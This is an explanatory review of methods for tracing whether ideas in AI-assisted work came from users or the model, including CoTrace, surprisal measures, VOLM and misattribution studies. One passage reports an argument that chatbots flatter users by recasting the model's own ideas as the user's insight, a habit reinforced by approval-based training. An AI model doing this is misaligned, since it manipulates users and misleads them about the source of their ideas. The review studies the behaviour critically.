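Matching three-word runs works badly for finding out whose ideas people keep, because paraphrasing an idea can change its score. Suppose the lake researcher pastes this sentence from the model's reply into a paper: "Salt reduces the number of grazers, which lets the algae multiply." None of its nine three-word runs appeared in the researcher's question, which asked whether salt kills the tiny animals that graze on algae. The sentence therefore scores 9 ÷ 9 = 1, which counts it as entirely the AI's, although the researcher supplied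 the idea. If the researcher instead rewrites the model's phosphorus suggestion in fresh words, that passage can score 0, even though the idea came from the model.

Checking only the prompt being answered causes a further error. If the researcher types "salt kills the grazers" in the first message and the model first repeats the phrase in answer to the third, the check wrongly counts it as the AI's. Searching all the user's earlier messages would fix this, but it would still miss ideas the model had paraphrased.

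Word matching misses paraphrase, so Jo and Raghavan also tried a version that compares meanings. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and treats two sentences as matching if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (identical embeddings score 1). People's scores on the two versions were closely correlated, at no less than 0.94 for the stories and 0.89 for the pitches.

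That is reassuring about these experiments, in which 91 per cent of the chatbot users writing stories, and 83 per cent of those writing pitches, asked for at least one complete draft. It is less reassuring about research conversations, because nobody has shown that the embedding version would match a one-line question about grazers to a page on "the trophic release framework". The story writers also spent up to five minutes outlining their characters, conflict and plot before they could use the chatbot. Anyone who gave the chatbot that outline and kept its draft would get a high AI score even though the plot was their own.

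### Tracing requirements

Kim and colleagues built a tool, CoTrace, that ignores matching words and traces who decided what the finished work should be like. It represents a goal g as an outcome o and a set of requirements:

g = (o, {r₁, r₂, …, rₖ})

If the researcher and the model plan a tank experiment together, the outcome is the plan. Its requirements might include unsalted tanks for comparison and an oxygen sensor at the bottom of every tank. Each requirement must be something that one of them stated and that a reviewer could mark as met or not met.

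CoTrace works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each message into single actions, such as requesting or suggesting something. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
2. The model lists the requirements and records which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. For each requirement, the software selects earlier turns with a similar meaning. The model then judges whether each action in those turns dealt with the requirement directly (4 or 5 points), influenced it indirectly (1 to 3 points) or had no bearing on it (0 points). Actions in the turn where the requirement first appeared get 5 points.
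4. The software adds up the points.

For party p, role ρ and requirement r, the total is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over the actions a by party p that have role ρ,

where I(a → r) is the number of points that action a gets for requirement r. Suppose the researcher asks, "could it be something in the bottom water?", and the model later says that every tank needs an oxygen sensor at the bottom. If the question gets 2 points for indirect influence and the model's sentence gets 5, the model did 5 ÷ 7, or 71 per cent, of the shaping of that requirement. If the question gets 3 points, the figure drops to about 63 per cent. The percentages therefore depend on a points scale that Kim and colleagues chose, much as Shapley shares depend on the values that somebody assigns.

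Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, the models supplied 11 to 26 per cent of the shaping and 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. They rarely set the overall goal but contributed more to sub-goals and most to individual requirements. In data analysis, for example, they created 47 per cent of the requirements. Most of the identifiable models were from the GPT-4 and Gemini 2 generations, so today's models may contribute more.

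Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had stated and traced 18 of them to users' reactions to a draft, a plan or other material from the model. Counting who stated each requirement would have given the model no credit for those 18.

The model's share also depends on how the user writes. In simulations, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both user and assistant in tasks such as planning a trip or writing a literature review. The assistant created 31 per cent of the requirements when the simulated user had no special instructions. Its share rose to 51 per cent when the user could steer with open questions, and to 70 per cent when the user could be vague. When one vague user suggested that two mathematical problems might be relevant to a literature review, the assistant turned this into several firm requirements, including that the section be one flowing narrative without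 subheadings.

Each of those figures comes from 96 sessions, half in a chat-like setting and half in one where the assistant could act without sending a message. Vagueness raised the assistant's share by 39 points overall, but by only 32 points in the chat-like setting and 18 in the other. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

The setting made a difference even when nobody told the user to be vague. Across 288 runs, assistants created 42.9 per cent of the requirements when they had to send a message before using a tool, and 24.5 per cent when they didn't. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the chance a message gives the assistant to propose plans. But CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states, so an assistant that makes a decision silently while using a tool may get no credit for it. Some of the difference could therefore reflect how much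 the assistants wrote down rather than how much they decided.

One of CoTrace's developers tested its accuracy by checking a sample of what it had extracted from 37 conversations. The developer accepted 96.6 per cent of the goals, 92.2 per cent of the requirements and 95.1 per cent of the influence labels. The developer checked only what the tool had found, so these figures don't measure what it missed. The mistakes also matter more here than their number suggests, because six of the nine wrong influence labels named the wrong party. In some of those six, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the specific requirement, but CoTrace credited the user with most of the shaping.

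The main findings held when Kim and colleagues corrupted up to 30 per cent of the labels at random. They repeated this 300 times, and users still did most of the shaping every time. But random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a judging model's errors may all be in the same direction. GPT-5.2, the usual judge, traced 37 per cent of requirements to the assistant, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, traced 77 per cent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely than Llama did, so the method seems to need a capable judge.

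CoTrace also needs the whole conversation, and it gives little credit for choosing between options. One person whose conversation it analysed complained that it didn't register "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". This is a serious gap, because choosing can supply a lot of information.

A more basic problem for the lake researcher is that CoTrace's instructions tell the judging model not to count content or advice as requirements. "Salt kills the grazers" and "the sediment releases phosphorus" are content, so CoTrace would not trace either. It could show who decided that the experiment needed an oxygen sensor, but not who thought of the explanation that the sensor would test.

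### Measuring how predictable the text was

Another approach starts from the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text, so less expected text has higher surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, their surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole text.

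Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use surprisal to define a human share. They compute the surprisal of the AI's output y twice, first with no prompt and then with the user's input x in front of it:

I(y) = −log₂ p(y)

I(y | x) = −log₂ p(y | x)

The first quantity is the self-information of the output. The difference between the two is the mutual information of input and output, meaning the part of the surprisal that disappears once the input is known. The human share φ is the ratio of mutual information to self-information:

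φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] ÷ I(y)

Suppose the model's reply to the lake researcher has a surprisal of 400 bits with no prompt and 300 bits after the researcher's message. The message lowered the surprisal by 100 bits, making that exact reply 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. The human share is therefore 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25.

Xie and colleagues tested the formula on cases where it was obvious which texts had more human input. They took 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. Models then polished the full text or wrote a new version from a summary, the title alone or, except for the poems, a subject of two to four words. The measured human share generally fell in that order. The pattern also held when Llama 3 or Mixtral, whose probabilities anyone can compute, scored text by GPT-4o and other models whose probabilities were unavailable.

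The measure's rankings also matched human judgments. For each of 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs, three annotators chose the one with the greater human contribution. Their majority choice matched the formula's ranking 95.93 per cent of the time, and all three agreed with each other on 91.47 per cent of the pairs. But Xie and colleagues had included only pairs whose measured shares differed by more than 0.1, and had told the annotators to judge contribution by the proportion of information that came from the human. The result therefore shows that people who accept this definition rank clear cases much as the formula does, but not that they would choose the definition themselves or that 0.25 is the right figure for any particular text.

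The human share also depends on how much the model writes. It fell when Xie and colleagues asked for longer articles from the same titles. If the lake researcher's message accounts for 100 of the 400 bits in a reply, the share is 0.25. If it accounts for 100 of the 2,000 bits in a page on "the trophic release framework", the share is 0.05, even though the researcher's idea is still the central claim.

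Another problem is that the formula compares the user's message with no prompt at all. Suppose that naming the topic, algal blooms after road salting, would alone have lowered the reply's surprisal from 400 bits to 320. The rest of the message, including the grazing idea, then removed only 20 bits. Measured against a prompt that names the topic, the human share is 20 ÷ 320, or about 0.06, so most of the formula's 0.25 is credit for naming the topic.

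Often nobody has the prompt, so Xie and colleagues also estimate the smallest human share that could plausibly lie behind a text. They assume that, whatever the prompt was, it made the text fairly likely. In mathematical terms, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must exceed a threshold τ. For a text of N tokens, this limits the surprisal that can remain after the prompt to −N log₂ τ, and the minimum share is

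φ̂ = [I(y) + N log₂ τ] ÷ I(y).

If the 400-bit reply is 400 tokens long and the threshold allows 0.8 bits per token, at most 320 bits can remain, so the user supplied at least 80 of the 400 bits, a share of at least 0.2.

This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87 per cent of the same pairs, but once the threshold is fixed, its result depends only on the text's average surprisal per token. Any sufficiently unusual text therefore gets a high human share, whoever wrote it, and a very predictable text can get a share below zero.

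### Comparing a text with what a model would write anyway

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) deals with the missing prompt differently, by comparing a document with a baseline, the output a model produces from the task description alone, without the user's ideas. The name comes from Value Over Replacement Player, a baseball statistic that compares a player with one any team could sign cheaply.

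For a news article, the task description is the headline. The procedure has five steps:

1. A model writes a baseline article from the headline.
2. The model extracts equal numbers of facts from the real article and the baseline article.
3. It writes new articles from the headline and each list of facts, keeping them about as long as the originals.
4. It computes how probable each rebuilt article is, given the headline alone.
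5. If the articles rebuilt from the real one are still significantly less probable than those rebuilt from the baseline, the software deletes some facts from both lists and returns to step 3.

The score in step 4 is the average log-probability per token,

s = (1/n) × log p(D̂ | T),

where D̂ is the rebuilt article, n is its length in tokens and T is the headline. Once the difference is no longer statistically significant, the procedure stops and reports

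VOLM = 1 − (fraction of the facts still left).

If an article has to lose 70 per cent of its facts before it becomes as predictable as the baseline, it scores 0.7. The model rebuilds every article before scoring it, so that the author's phrasing has less effect on the score.

Sharma and colleagues show which facts the procedure removed from an article headlined "Venezuela detains six military, police officials". In one run, it deleted seven of ten facts, including where and when individual officers had been arrested and what a detainee's daughter had demanded. It kept the facts that the authorities had arrested six members of the security forces, that President Maduro denied holding political prisoners, and that he accused the opposition of fomenting violence. The headline nearly states the first of these, and a model could easily guess the other two. By this measure, the reporter contributed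 the deleted facts, which someone had to go and find out.

The median score was 0.7 for 100 news articles written by people and 0.0 for 100 articles the model had generated from the same headlines. The averages were 0.67 and 0.07, so the method separates the two groups well.

Scores for single articles are less dependable. The main version of the software tries deleting each fact in turn, then removes the one whose loss leaves the article most predictable. This is slow because a list of ten facts can require 55 trial deletions (10 + 9 + … + 1), each with its own rebuilt articles. A faster version deletes facts from the end of the list. Sharma and colleagues call it a promising alternative, but for articles by people its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with those of the slower version. The Venezuelan article scored 0.7 on one version and 1.0 on the other. The stopping rule also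 adds some uncertainty because it relies on a significance test, which detects smaller differences as the number of rebuilt articles grows. Running more of them can therefore raise an article's score.

### Style and the choice of evaluator

Rebuilding the text removes much, but not all, of its style. To see how much remains, Sharma and colleagues scored articles in sets of 100. These scores are higher than those for single articles, so they can be compared only with each other.

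| Articles | Source of the content | Score for the set |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | People | 1.0 |
| The same, reduced to bullet points and rewritten by Llama | People | 1.0 |
| The same, translated into German and back by Llama | People | 1.0 |
| The same, translated into Korean and back by Llama | People | 0.9 |
| Written by Llama, then reworded by a paraphrasing program | Llama | 0.6 |
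| Written by another model, Qwen 3 8B | Qwen | 0.5 |

In the first four rows, AI rewriting barely lowered the score, which is good for people who use AI to translate or polish their own ideas. The last two rows show the method's main weakness, since those articles scored 0.5 and 0.6 even though no person added anything to them.

Part of the reason is that individual word choices survive when the text is condensed and rewritten. In one article about a Christmas song, Llama had written "melancholic melody" and the paraphrasing program had changed this to "mournful melody". When Llama condensed and rewrote each version, it kept that version's adjective. Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by forcing each fact into a fixed form (subject, action, object, quantity, date and quotation) and replacing its verb with a standard one. This cut the gap between Llama's articles and their reworded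 versions by 72 per cent compared with simply condensing the text.

The Qwen result also points to a problem that better fact extraction can't solve. The evaluator, the model that writes the baseline and computes the probabilities, was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The score measures what that model would not have written. Today's leading models know much more, and if one of them gave the lake researcher an explanation that Llama would not have produced, the method would count it as the researcher's contribution.

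A stronger evaluator would probably lower many people's scores, because it could predict more of what they wrote. The natural choice of evaluator would be the model the person used, but companies often don't release the probabilities the calculation needs. Sharma and colleagues suggest using several evaluators.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, avoid the baseline. They trained a classifier to predict from a reworded outline of a document whether its ideas came from a person or an AI. It flagged 94.9 per cent of AI-written documents as AI when the prompt gave only a topic, but 6.8 per cent when the prompt gave a full outline of a human document. A detector based on wording still flagged 92.4 per cent of the documents written from full outlines. The classifier also flagged 68 per cent of 50 stories that people had written from an AI's plans. But its training labels came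 from a wording detector, and it sorts whole documents into human or AI, so a report containing both the researcher's grazing idea and the model's phosphorus idea has no correct label.

### What surprisal leaves out

Surprisal doesn't measure truth. If the researcher had asked whether the phases of the moon cause the blooms, a reply about the moon would have been extremely unlikely without that question, so the researcher's measured share could easily have been larger than it was for the grazers. Similarly, a journalist who invented an interview would raise an article's score on Value Over Language Model, because the model could not have predicted the invented quotations.

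These methods also don't measure how good a contribution is. Xie and colleagues warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality, and Sharma and colleagues write that "value" in their method does not mean merit. Sensible explanations are often predictable. If a model asked to explain blooms after road salting would mention grazers anyway, a researcher whose report proposed that explanation would score almost nothing for it, even if they had worked it out alone. The two-year gap and the oxygen readings would score much higher, because no model could guess them from the task description. Sharma and colleagues therefore say that nobody should treat a low score as proof that an AI supplied the ideas.

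Whatever these two methods don't attribute to the human includes the AI's arbitrary choices of wording as well as its ideas. In the worked example, the researcher's message accounts for 100 of the 400 bits, but the other 300 are not all new ideas. A model that chose between two equally likely synonyms 300 times would generate 300 bits without adding an idea. Xie and colleagues found that the human share generally fell when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The user had contributed as much as before, but the AI's apparent share grew because its wording had become less predictable.

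A Value Over Language Model score doesn't measure how much of a text came from a person. The typical news article written by a person scored 0.7, but the other 0.3 can't be an AI's contribution, because journalists wrote those articles before ChatGPT existed. The 0.3 represents facts that people reported but a model could have predicted. Even a score of 0 for the lake report wouldn't show whether the phosphorus explanation came from the researcher, the model or a textbook.

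## How often do users credit the AI wrongly, and in which direction?

CoTrace and similar tools analyse what happened in a conversation. To find out how often users get the credit wrong, researchers must also ask users what they think happened and compare their answers with the analysis.

The most useful figure for the lake researcher's mistake would be the share of users' own ideas that they later credit to the AI:

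overcrediting rate = (user's ideas later credited to the AI) ÷ (all ideas the user supplied)

The opposite mistake needs a separate rate:

undercrediting rate = (AI's ideas later claimed by the user) ÷ (all ideas the AI added)

The lake researcher supplied one idea and wrongly credited it to the AI, so the overcrediting rate was 100 per cent. The AI also added one idea, which the researcher credited correctly, so the undercrediting rate was zero.

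No published study seems to have measured how often users give an AI too much or too little credit in ordinary conversations. That would require a record of each conversation, a judge to sort its ideas by source, and users who later answer questions about each idea. Existing studies instead test memory for very short texts, ask people to estimate the AI's share of a whole piece of work, or ask how much credit an AI would deserve in an imagined case.

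### The user's ideas credited to the AI

The closest evidence comes from the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues. In one part of it, a chatbot helped participants write up their own ideas, which resembles what happened to the lake researcher. The table gives the estimated error rates a week later for all four ways of working, including mistakes about who wrote the sentence.

| How the idea arose | How the sentence arose | Wrong about the idea | Wrong about the sentence |
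|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 7.6% (credited the AI) | 8.5% (credited the AI) |
| Alone | With the chatbot | 36.0% (credited the AI) | 20.0% (claimed it) |
| With the chatbot | Alone | 62.3% (claimed it) | 21.0% (credited the AI) |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 20.7% (claimed it) | 10.8% (claimed it) |

The 36 per cent in the second row is probably too high an estimate of how often people say the AI had their idea. The question was whether participants had come up with the idea "on your own or with AI-support", so someone could choose the second answer while still believing the idea was mostly theirs. Participants also saw only the finished sentence, without the keywords they had first typed, so they may have counted any detail the chatbot added as part of the idea.

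Other features of the experiment could make the figure too low for research conversations. The chatbot produced about a sentence per idea, whereas the lake researcher got back a page of detail under a new name. Unlike the participants, though, the researcher could reread the chat.

These rates also affect how far to trust a user who says that an idea came from the AI. Suppose a chatbot wrote up 200 ideas, 100 of them the user's own and 100 that arose with its help, and the user remembers their sources as well as the participants did. The user would credit the AI with about 36 of their own ideas and 79 of the others, so 31 per cent of the ideas credited to the AI would be the user's. If the user had supplied 180 of the 200 ideas, that share would rise to 80 per cent. Someone who supplies most of the ideas can therefore be wrong about most of those they credit to the AI, even if they remember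 an idea's source correctly more often than not.

Asking users how sure they are would not help much in spotting their mistakes. When participants had done everything alone, they were about 11 points more confident (on a scale from 0 to 100) in their correct answers about where ideas came from than in their wrong ones. When the chatbot had written up their own idea, the gap was less than 2 points and could easily have been chance, yet their average confidence was still about 80. At the end of the experiment, participants also overestimated how many ideas they had traced correctly, by 12 per cent on average.

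### The AI's ideas claimed by the user

Participants made the opposite mistake even more often (62 per cent, third row of the table). This figure is less reliable than the 36 per cent, because the experiment recorded whether participants had used the chatbot for an idea, not who had thought of it. In the chatbot condition, they could fill in the idea boxes only by pasting text from the chat and deleting words. Some may have typed their own idea into the chat and pasted back the reply. They would have been wrong to say that they had worked without AI support, but right that the idea was theirs. This problem doesn't affect the ideas that participants produced with the chatbot locked.

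Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing. It estimates that people who recognised a sentence remembered the source of its idea 39 per cent of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 43 per cent of those guesses favoured the AI. Averaged over the four ways of working, this implies the following error rates:

- own ideas credited to the AI: (1 − 0.39) × 0.43 = 26 per cent
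- AI-supported ideas claimed: (1 − 0.39) × 0.57 = 35 per cent

So for ideas, participants in the experiment tended to undercredit the AI. For wording, 60 per cent of guesses favoured the AI, but this may be partly due to the decoy sentences that the researchers mixed in, some of which contained invented names that a few participants took as a sign of AI. For sentences that participants had really produced, the two errors were about equally common. On average across the rows of the table, they credited the AI with about 15 per cent of the sentences they had written alone, and claimed as their own about 15 per cent of those the chatbot had helped to write.

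People may also claim too much credit when they describe their working lives. Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026), in *Who's driving?*, studied Anthropic's published interviews with 125 creative professionals, including novelists, photographers and musicians. Many interviewees described handing large parts of a project to an AI and then said they made all the decisions. Nine experienced professionals from similar fields read 120 of the interviews, with the passages about who was in charge removed, and estimated the AI's share of the work. Their average estimates were 32 per cent for developing the ideas and 24 per cent for authorship.

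Vintar and colleagues expected most creative professionals to underestimate the AI's contribution, and conclude that their results "weakly support this view". The support may be even weaker than that, because a person can make every decision while an AI supplies a third of the ideas, so a claim to be in charge doesn't contradict the raters' estimates. The raters also disagreed about what they were rating. The design rater gave the AI no authorship because the law doesn't allow it to be an author. Since each field had only one rater, nobody can tell such differences of opinion from real differences between fields.

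One of their own examples shows how an outside rater can give the AI too much credit. A freelance photographer described adding red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress at a client's request, using an AI tool in Photoshop that generated the changes in 15 minutes. The photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions "most of the time", but the rater put the AI's share of the ideas at 90 per cent. The idea for this project came from the client, and the AI's large contribution was to carrying it out.

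The same study counted phrases such as "I use AI" and "I make decisions". Phrases about AI were most common where the interviewer asked how AI fitted into the work, and phrases about human control returned where the interviewer asked who was driving the decisions. The questions alone could produce this pattern, so it is poor evidence of self-deception.

*Dead Cognitions* (2026) gives a reason to expect users to credit the AI too little, but doesn't measure how often they do. It argues that chatbots often present their own ideas as the user's insight. A user writes something muddled, the model replies as if the user had been "getting at" a clear point, and the user accepts the point as their own. Suppose the lake researcher had typed only "maybe something in the mud?" and the model had answered, "You've put your finger on it: the sediment is releasing phosphorus." The researcher had hinted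 at the sediment, but the model introduced the phosphorus. The paper argues that training on people's approval strengthens this habit, because the people who rate the answers enjoy the same compliment. The argument is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving users the same idea with and without the compliment, then asking them later whose it was.

### Ten people who saw an analysis of their own chats

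The user study by Kim and colleagues found signs of errors in both directions. Ten frequent AI users, working in pairs, planned one trip with a language model and another with a human partner. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they and the model had contributed to shaping the goals and to carrying them out. They then rated everything again after seeing an analysis of their chat with the model by CoTrace, which traces who set the requirements for the work.

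| What they rated | Average change | Average size of change, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own part in carrying out the work | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| AI's part in carrying out the work | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own part in shaping the goals | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI's part in shaping the goals | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The clearest change was in how much of the execution participants credited to themselves. They lowered their own share by 1.8 points on average, and since the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, was also 1.8, nobody raised it. This suggests that they had at first claimed too much credit for tasks such as looking up sights and writing the itinerary.

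Shaping the goals is closer to having ideas, and here some participants decided they had given the AI too much credit and others too little. The ten participants changed their ratings of the AI by 16 points in total (10 × 1.6), with a net drop of 4, so the reductions added up to 10 points and the increases to 6. The average change was a drop of 0.4 points. With changes of this size, the standard error of that average must be at least 0.5 points, which is larger than the drop. The result is therefore no evidence that users in general overcredit the AI with shaping their goals.

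Participants' interview comments point in the opposite direction. Nine of the ten said the tool had helped them notice something new, and several were surprised by how much the AI had decided. One agreed with the results but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". These participants may have discovered many small decisions by the AI while also realising that they had set the overall direction themselves, but ten people are too few to tell.

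A change of mind also doesn't prove that the first opinion was wrong. Participants had seen numerical scores, and people tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think participants also relied on the explanations linked to the scores. A comparison group who saw altered scores would have shown how far people follow any number they are given. Another group could have reread their chats without the tool, since rereading alone might have changed their minds.

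Better information about who did what doesn't settle how much credit a person deserves, either. In a small follow-up, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed how two students had used an AI for the same assignment. With CoTrace's help, they revised their estimates of the students' reliance on the AI in three of four cases. They saw broadly similar use, yet one would have given a student's work 0 and the other would have left it at 100.

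### Credit for a whole piece of work

Other researchers have asked people how much of a finished piece feels like their own. These ratings are easy to collect, but it is hard to judge whether they are right or wrong.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had 640 people invent a product for university students. In most versions of the task that involved a model, participants first typed an idea of up to 15 words. In one version, the model then rewrote the idea in a single step. In another, it offered suggestions and the participants did the rewriting. Afterwards, participants rated who had done more of the creative thinking on a scale from 0 (the human did most) to 100 (the AI did most). The average was 40 in both versions, but individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 25 points.

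Among people whose ideas the model rewrote, the average of 40 may be too little credit for the AI, or it may be reasonable. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, about new uses for car parts, 18 of 20 people sampled from the rewriting version had accepted the model's text without adding anything. But they had supplied the original idea, and someone who thinks the idea matters more than the elaboration could reasonably give the AI less than half the credit. Maier and colleagues did not measure the AI's true share, so their data can't show which reading is right.

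The earlier experiment also shows why ownership ratings need a baseline. People who had worked without any AI rated their ownership at 6.11 out of 7, while people whose idea the model had rewritten rated theirs at 5.03. The model's involvement therefore lowered the rating by about one point, although comparing 5.03 with the top of the scale would suggest a drop of about two.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, compared people's feelings with a measure of what the AI had contributed. They asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1 available in a side panel, then checked the finished essay for phrases copied from the model's replies and for similar meanings. They first removed anything in the replies that restated what the participant had already written, because models often rephrase users' ideas. Few studies do this, and without it the lake researcher's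 grazing idea would count as the AI's.

Participants' sense of authorship was related to how much of the AI's material they used. After every exchange, they rated their confidence that they could finish the essay alone. The 83 people whose confidence fell by at least two points on the seven-point scale used more of the AI's material than the 171 whose confidence stayed stable, and they also felt less like the authors. But this difference between groups doesn't show how accurate any one person was, and someone who correctly feels that half an essay is theirs may still be wrong about which half.

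Park and colleagues also found that with each exchange, people's self-confidence fell by about 0.12 points on average and their trust in the model rose by about 0.11. In the action projection experiments, where people credited a partner with their own answers, the credit they gave depended strongly on how capable they believed the partner was. A long conversation might therefore make users more likely to credit the AI with their own ideas. The essay study didn't test this, because its questions were about the essay as a whole.

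*When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution* (Treuillier and Lalanne, 2026) found that heavy users of an AI tended to misjudge how much of a text they had written, while lighter users were more accurate. The paper calls this awareness "authorship calibration". Part of the difference may be arithmetic. If the AI wrote 2 per cent of a text, a user who says it wrote nothing is off by only 2 points, but if it wrote half, the user can be off by up to 50 points in either direction. The result shows how large users' errors were, but not whether they gave the AI too much credit or too little.

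Their data are also old. They come from *CoAuthor* (2022), a collection of 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote with versions of GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. GPT-3 mainly helped by continuing a text, so the result is better evidence about wording than about who had the ideas.

### What people declare

Users can know that an AI wrote something and still not say so. Fiona Draxler and colleagues named this gap in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), based on experiments where people wrote postcards to a friend with help. Participants didn't feel that they had written the AI's text themselves, yet they were less likely to mention the AI's involvement than another person's. They did this even though 43.3 per cent in one experiment and 61.5 per cent in another wanted disclosure of AI involvement to be mandatory.

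Because of the mistakes that Zindulka and colleagues found, a person who has forgotten the AI's help may falsely declare the work as theirs alone, just as someone hiding that help would. Counting missing acknowledgements therefore can't show how many people are mistaken about where their ideas came from. It also can't show overcrediting, since a person who wrongly believes that the AI had an idea may still not acknowledge it.

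People also apply different standards to humans and machines. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) reports a survey of 155 knowledge workers who imagined writing a text at a large technology company, some with a colleague and others with an AI system. They rated how much authorship credit their partner should get for various contributions. The AI consistently got less than the colleague for equivalent work.

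This may not be an error. Participants knew from the scenario what the partner had contributed, so they didn't have to remember or work out whose idea it was. Credit also serves purposes that matter less for an AI, such as building a reputation and making someone answerable for mistakes. A person could accept that an AI found the phosphorus explanation and still think that only people should be authors. Participants did think it was important to disclose the AI's involvement. The results of He and colleagues therefore describe how much credit people think an AI deserves, which can differ from how much they think it contributed.

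Researchers' declarations of AI use vary a good deal. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, reports that AI took part in design, statistical checks, review and editing, and describes one model as the project's "research architect". Bronder "selected the research questions", which leaves open whether a person or a model first proposed them. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, claims credit for the conceptual framework and the "argument structure", but says AI tools helped with drafting, formatting and "structural organization", so a reader can't tell which structural decisions were Li's and which the tools helped with.

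Both statements may be accurate, but neither allows anyone to trace a particular idea. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a proposal for research in information theory, recommends that authors describe the main components they developed with AI, the earlier work behind them and how they fitted into the result. If an AI supplied a key lemma (a smaller result used to prove a theorem), the lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution even after the authors have checked it. Such a description would be much more informative than calling a theorem "human-proved" or "AI-proved". It would still depend on authors knowing where each component came from, and those who write their declaration from memory months later are likely to get some of it wrong.

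### Who and what researchers haven't studied

The biggest gap in these studies is research ideas. None of them followed scientists through a conversation with an AI about their own problem and later asked whether they or the AI had supplied each idea. The closest tasks were inventing products, planning trips and suggesting ways to reduce plastic waste, and most participants had probably not thought about these for long beforehand.

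It is hard to predict how researchers would differ. Someone who has suspected the grazers for a year should remember having the idea better than someone who thought of it during an experiment. But the model may also restate that idea dozens of times over several weeks, adding terms and predictions, until the researcher remembers the model's version instead of the original. Researchers who rework the model's suggestions should tend to make the opposite error and claim them as their own, as people did with ideas they had improved in the experiments on unconscious plagiarism.

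The participants were also a narrow group. Most of those in the memory experiment used AI at least several times a week, all lived in the United States or Britain, and nearly all were native English speakers. People new to AI, research teams, and people who already believe they have made a discovery with an AI's help may make different mistakes. In a team, for example, a person can confuse the AI's idea with a colleague's.

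Better models could change how often users misattribute ideas, and in which direction, even if human memory stays the same. When a model adds more ideas of its own, users have more to claim by mistake. Users who credit an idea to the AI are also more likely to be right, because more of the ideas are the AI's, just as users who supplied most of the ideas themselves were more likely to be wrong. The memory experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind those of late 2026.

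Anthropic's collection also contains interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Vintar and colleagues left these out because their study was about creative work. The interviews could show how scientists describe the AI's part in their research, but checking whether those descriptions are right would require the scientists' conversations with the AI.

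## Which controlled tests can show where an idea came from?

A controlled test changes what one party knows and checks whether the answers change too. Asking people where an idea came from measures only what they believe about its origin. Researchers settled two older disputes with controlled tests, and their designs need only small changes to work on a language model.

### Showing two people different pictures

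In an ordinary session of facilitated communication, the facilitator hears the question, so a sensible answer could come from either the facilitator or the client. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues published a test that could show which of them it came from. The blog post *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?* describes the test, held at the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady, New York. The nine facilitators believed firmly in the method and told their clients that the aim was to show others it was real. The 12 clients were the centre's most competent users of the method, and nine of them reportedly typed full sentences with support.

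The clients had to name pictures of everyday objects. In some trials only the client saw the picture, and typed either with the facilitator's support or without physical contact. In others the client and facilitator each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes a different one. Judges unfamiliar with the method marked the answers. Across 180 trials, they found no clear correct response to the client's picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture, according to the study's summary, reprinted in *Abstracts*.

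The decisive trials are those in which the facilitator and the client saw different pictures. The answers correctly named what the facilitator had seen, which pressure on the client can't explain. Trials that hide the picture from the facilitator show only that the client then fails, and supporters of the method still object that people with autism can struggle to find words under pressure.

Later reviews agree. *Facilitated communication and authorship* calls the experimental evidence for control by facilitators "unequivocal". *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, found nothing published in the following years to change that conclusion.

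### Mixing in readings meant for somebody else

Tests of mediums had a different weakness, because the person judging the reading was usually the sitter, the person it was for. In 2001 Gary Schwartz and colleagues reported that sitters rated 77 to 83 per cent of mediums' statements as definitely correct. *A Critique of Schwartz et al.'s After-Death Communication Studies* (Wiseman and O'Keeffe, 2001) describes three serious faults in the work.

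The sitters knew that the readings were theirs, so they could make vague statements fit. One agreed that her father was speaking about the loss of a child, then that this had happened twice, then three times. The mediums could also pick up information about the sitters. In most readings, sitters answered "yes" or "no" aloud, which could reveal their age, sex and feelings, and a researcher who knew one of the sitters chatted with the mediums.

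The remaining fault was an unfair comparison. Schwartz and colleagues turned 70 of the statements into questions such as "Who loved to dance?" and asked 68 students to guess the answers. The students got 36 per cent right. But as Wiseman and O'Keeffe point out, a medium scored whenever the sitter could match a statement to someone, while a student had to name the particular person the sitter had chosen.

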